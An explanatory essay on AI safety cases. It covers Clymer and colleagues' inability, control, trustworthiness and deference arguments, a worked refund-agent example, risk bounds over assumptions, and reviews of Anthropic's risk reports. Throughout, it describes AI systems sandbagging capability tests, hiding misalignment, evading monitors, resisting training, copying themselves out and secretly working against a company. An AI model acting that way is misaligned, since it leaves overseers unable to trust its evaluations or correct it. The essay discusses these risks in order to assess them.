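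*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to write safety cases, which six UK industries already used, for the most advanced AI. Developers first describe the whole system, including its human reviewers and ordinary software, and list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's parameters. Then they divide the system into parts and argue that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome, either alone or together with the others. Their overall claim is that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period is below a set limit, such as 0.1%.

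Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond:

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | What developers claim about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | It couldn't cause one under the restrictions in place |
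| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser judges it to be safe |

They expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move down the list as AI becomes more powerful. Tests of dangerous abilities can provide strong evidence about a weak system. But an AI that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities, so the inability argument would no longer apply.

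### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide on customers' requests for refunds. The shop will release it only if the probability of losing more than £100,000 to wrong refunds or theft in the first month is below 1%. Its safety case has three parts:

- **A verified component.** Refunds go through a small program, the payment gate. Engineers have proved that it pays at most £100 per request and accepts at most 10,000 requests a month. Losing more than £100,000 through the gate would therefore take more than 1,000 wrong refunds. The gate can't simply stop at a total of £100,000, because the shop owes its customers more than that in genuine refunds.
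- **A statistical bound.** The agent decided 300 randomly chosen past requests without approving a wrong refund.
- **An inability argument.** If the agent broke into the server that holds the shop's bank password, it could go around the gate and steal any amount. Testers set it easier versions of this break-in, and it failed them all.

The tests support a much stronger conclusion when combined with the gate, because without it a single mistake could cost a million pounds. If the agent approved wrong refunds on 8% of requests or more, it would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all 300 tests. If its rate is below 8%, the chance of more than 1,000 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests is also less than one in a billion. As long as the agent had at least a 2% chance of passing before it was tested, the chance that more than 1,000 wrong refunds get through the gate after it passes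 is still below one in a billion.

Each part also has defeaters, which are possible reasons it doesn't hold. The shop may install a different version of the gate than its engineers verified, or the proof may limit each payment to 100 without specifying the currency. Customers may discover a message that fools the agent and share it online, causing thousands of mistakes at once. The agent may have failed the break-in tests on purpose, or the testers may have missed an easier way in.

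To address some of these doubts, Clymer and colleagues suggest training the system on demonstrations by people who know how to do the task, which can reveal hidden abilities. If the system still fails at the task, and also at much easier versions of it, there is a margin of safety in case somebody later finds a better way to use the system. But ordinary training on demonstrations could miss an ability that the system exercises in a different way, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training.

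An adaptive system needs a further sub-claim that it will remain incapable while it learns. In one of their examples, an AI that can't help to make biological weapons learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the steps it was missing. They recommend that auditors keep checking whether the case still holds after release and withdraw approval if it doesn't. This is possible only if the developers still control the model, since they can't recall parameters they have released for download.

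### Why the weakest assumption dominates

A safety case can give a very small probability of harm and still be weak evidence. Let A mean that all its assumptions are true, and let X be the harm. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A),

and, since no probability is greater than 1,

P(X) ≤ P(not A) + P(X | A).

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this reasoning to claims about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), they argued that an estimate of a tiny risk is suspect if the argument behind it is much more likely to be flawed than the estimated event is to happen. If a proof limits the risk to one in a billion, but its model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the bound is

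0.01 + 0.000000001,

or almost exactly 1%. A better proof that limits the risk to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

For the refund agent, suppose the shop's engineers estimate how likely each assumption is to be false:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The gate in use matches the proof, and the proof limits the right thing | 0.1% |
| Next month's requests resemble the tests, and mistakes are independent | 1% |
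| The agent can't go around the gate | 2% |

The chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum, 3.1%, whether or not the three are related. Adding one in a billion makes no practical difference. The total is above the shop's limit of 1%, so the case doesn't meet its standard. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and even a perfect gate would only lower the total to 3%. The shop would do better to move the bank password to a separate network and to pause payments when refunds are unusually high. If those measures cut the third figure to 0.2% and the second to 0.5%, the total falls to 0.8% and the agent passes.

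The bound may be much higher than the real risk, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. If customers found a message that fooled the agent, staff might notice after a few hundred refunds. If the safety argument for the accelerator had contained a mistake, the Earth would probably have survived anyway. To take this into account, the shop needs evidence about what happens when its assumptions fail, which the proof doesn't provide.

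The percentages in the table are also judgements, because the shop has no collection of similar agents in which to count how often one gets around its gate. The engineers can calculate the one-in-a-billion figure but can only guess the 2%, and an error in the 2% matters far more.

A second argument can help if it would be enough by itself, because harm then requires both to fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if the 1% in each comes from the possibility that the agent is hiding its abilities, the chance that both fail is still about 1%.

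### How a real case fared

Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that models would act on aims their developers never intended, and so contribute to a later catastrophe, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's document.

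Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight routes to catastrophe from such misalignment, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. Its argument that the risk is low has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight on purpose. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered, and that monitoring would probably stop an attempt in time.

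Several of these claims depend on the first. For example, Anthropic argues that it saw no severe and widespread misalignment in earlier models and that its tests found none in the new ones. Both observations are good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden such misalignment. If they could, several parts of the argument fail together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than expected. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

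Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but this was a best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training working. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

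In safety-case terms, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted an argument from inability and were much less persuaded by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability weakens as models improve, so their agreement about July's models gives little confidence in the next ones. They also describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

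In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the argument relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but its own later tests and the lack of any reports of such automation persuaded it that the conclusion was right. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought July's models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

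Assumptions about safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, programs meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and gave that risk a worse rating as a result. Any earlier argument that assumed complete coverage had a false premise for most of a year.

Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. A company's safety case may leave out a threat, and reviewers who read nothing else may not notice. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, whose author wanted reviewers to concentrate on what might go wrong.

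Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that reviews of this kind come too early. Cotra, who worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. A model's good results on an alignment benchmark, for instance, may only mean that training taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants investigators to first gather much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. But a safety case can help decide which evidence to gather. The shop's table, for example, shows that its engineers need to know more about break-ins than about ordinary refunds.

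A safety case also makes little difference if a company will deploy the system whatever the reviewers find. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

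### Do the people who decide understand the case?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case is no longer evidence that the company behind it understands the system. Writing one used to require that understanding, but companies are now in a hurry, and an AI can write a coherent case that nobody in the company understands.

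They propose two additional documents. One records why the safety argument is coherent, what evidence it rests on and whether it agrees with what is known from other sources. It also lists the argument's simplifications and explains why each is accurate enough for the decision. In the refund example, the assumption that mistakes are independent would need such an explanation.

The other is a personal statement by the person who makes the decision. It must give evidence that they can explain the argument, the system, the decision and the way it was framed, and that they can reason with each of these, predict what would happen in new cases, and challenge and revise each one. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For example, an executive at the online shop might have to predict how much money the shop would lose if the gate worked but the agent approved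 every request (up to £1 million).

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write their code. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company. They began with a safety case published by Google DeepMind, but withdrew the claim about human oversight that they had taken from it. They also found three problems with the plan to shut down a misbehaving agent. People need time to respond after detecting a problem, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and its code may already be running in robots that customers have bought.

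These useful findings came from asking what a decision-maker would have to understand. But the method's designers ran the trial themselves, and they haven't yet checked whether their tests can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who has memorised it. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its risk assessment, and included the review. A manager who relied on such a review without understanding the assessment would be using the deference argument, which requires separate evidence that the adviser is trustworthy.

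### Limits on capability

Developers who can defend only an argument from inability could keep their systems weak enough for it to remain true. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

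The proposal needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects limits on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A safety case depends on whether a model can do particular things, such as evade a monitor, and two models that predict text equally well might differ in this. The companies would also have to agree on what evidence shows that safeguards are adequate, and some people think only a proof would be enough.

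### Is proof needed before deployment?

People who demand proof may be claiming either that deploying powerful AI without it is irresponsible or that doing so nearly always ends in catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could hold the first claim but not the second.

The argument for the second claim is that powerful AI will change the world so much that the result will be either very good or very bad, that far more of the possible results are bad because human values are complicated, and that only a proof could rule out all the bad ones. This argument would be strong if designers had to specify a goal once, for a system that pursued it perfectly. But developers can also train a system on many examples, limit what it can do, monitor it and correct it. These methods are not reliable enough to guarantee safety, but they make the outcome quite different from a random choice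 among possible goals. The lack of a safety proof is also not evidence that a system is dangerous.

People disagree on a central question, whether smaller failures will come before catastrophic ones. If they do, developers can study them and fix the cause while the damage is still limited. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. But a system may pursue an approximate goal harmlessly while it is weak, then find harmful ways to satisfy it as it becomes more capable. Developers may also suppress a symptom without removing its cause. The incidents so far show that some dangerous behaviour appears early and in survivable forms, but they don't show that all of it will.

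The decision to deploy depends on how much risk people should accept. A rough argument that a system might kill everyone may be reason enough not to switch it on, whereas the case for switching it on has to be strong. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower maximum probability for worse outcomes, as in aviation, and an especially low one for AI taking all power away from humanity. But delay is also risky if powerful AI could reduce other serious risks, and Bieger and colleagues thought waiting for a guarantee would be pointless because none would ever come.

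Someone can accept a very low limit on the risk of catastrophe without concluding that a proof is the way to meet it. If the limit is one in a million, a proof meets it only if the chance that its assumptions fail and cause a catastrophe is also below one in a million. Nobody has an exact specification of "good for people", so experts would have to check any proposed version for mistakes. Their failure to find one would be informal evidence, much like the evidence from examining the system itself.

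A more practical standard is to rule out every known route to catastrophe with an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Some of these arguments could be proofs of narrower properties, for example that a learner's errors stay within a limit or that no agent can bypass a gate. People who would prefer to delay deployment until such arguments exist may still work on tests and monitoring, because they expect companies to deploy powerful AI sooner.
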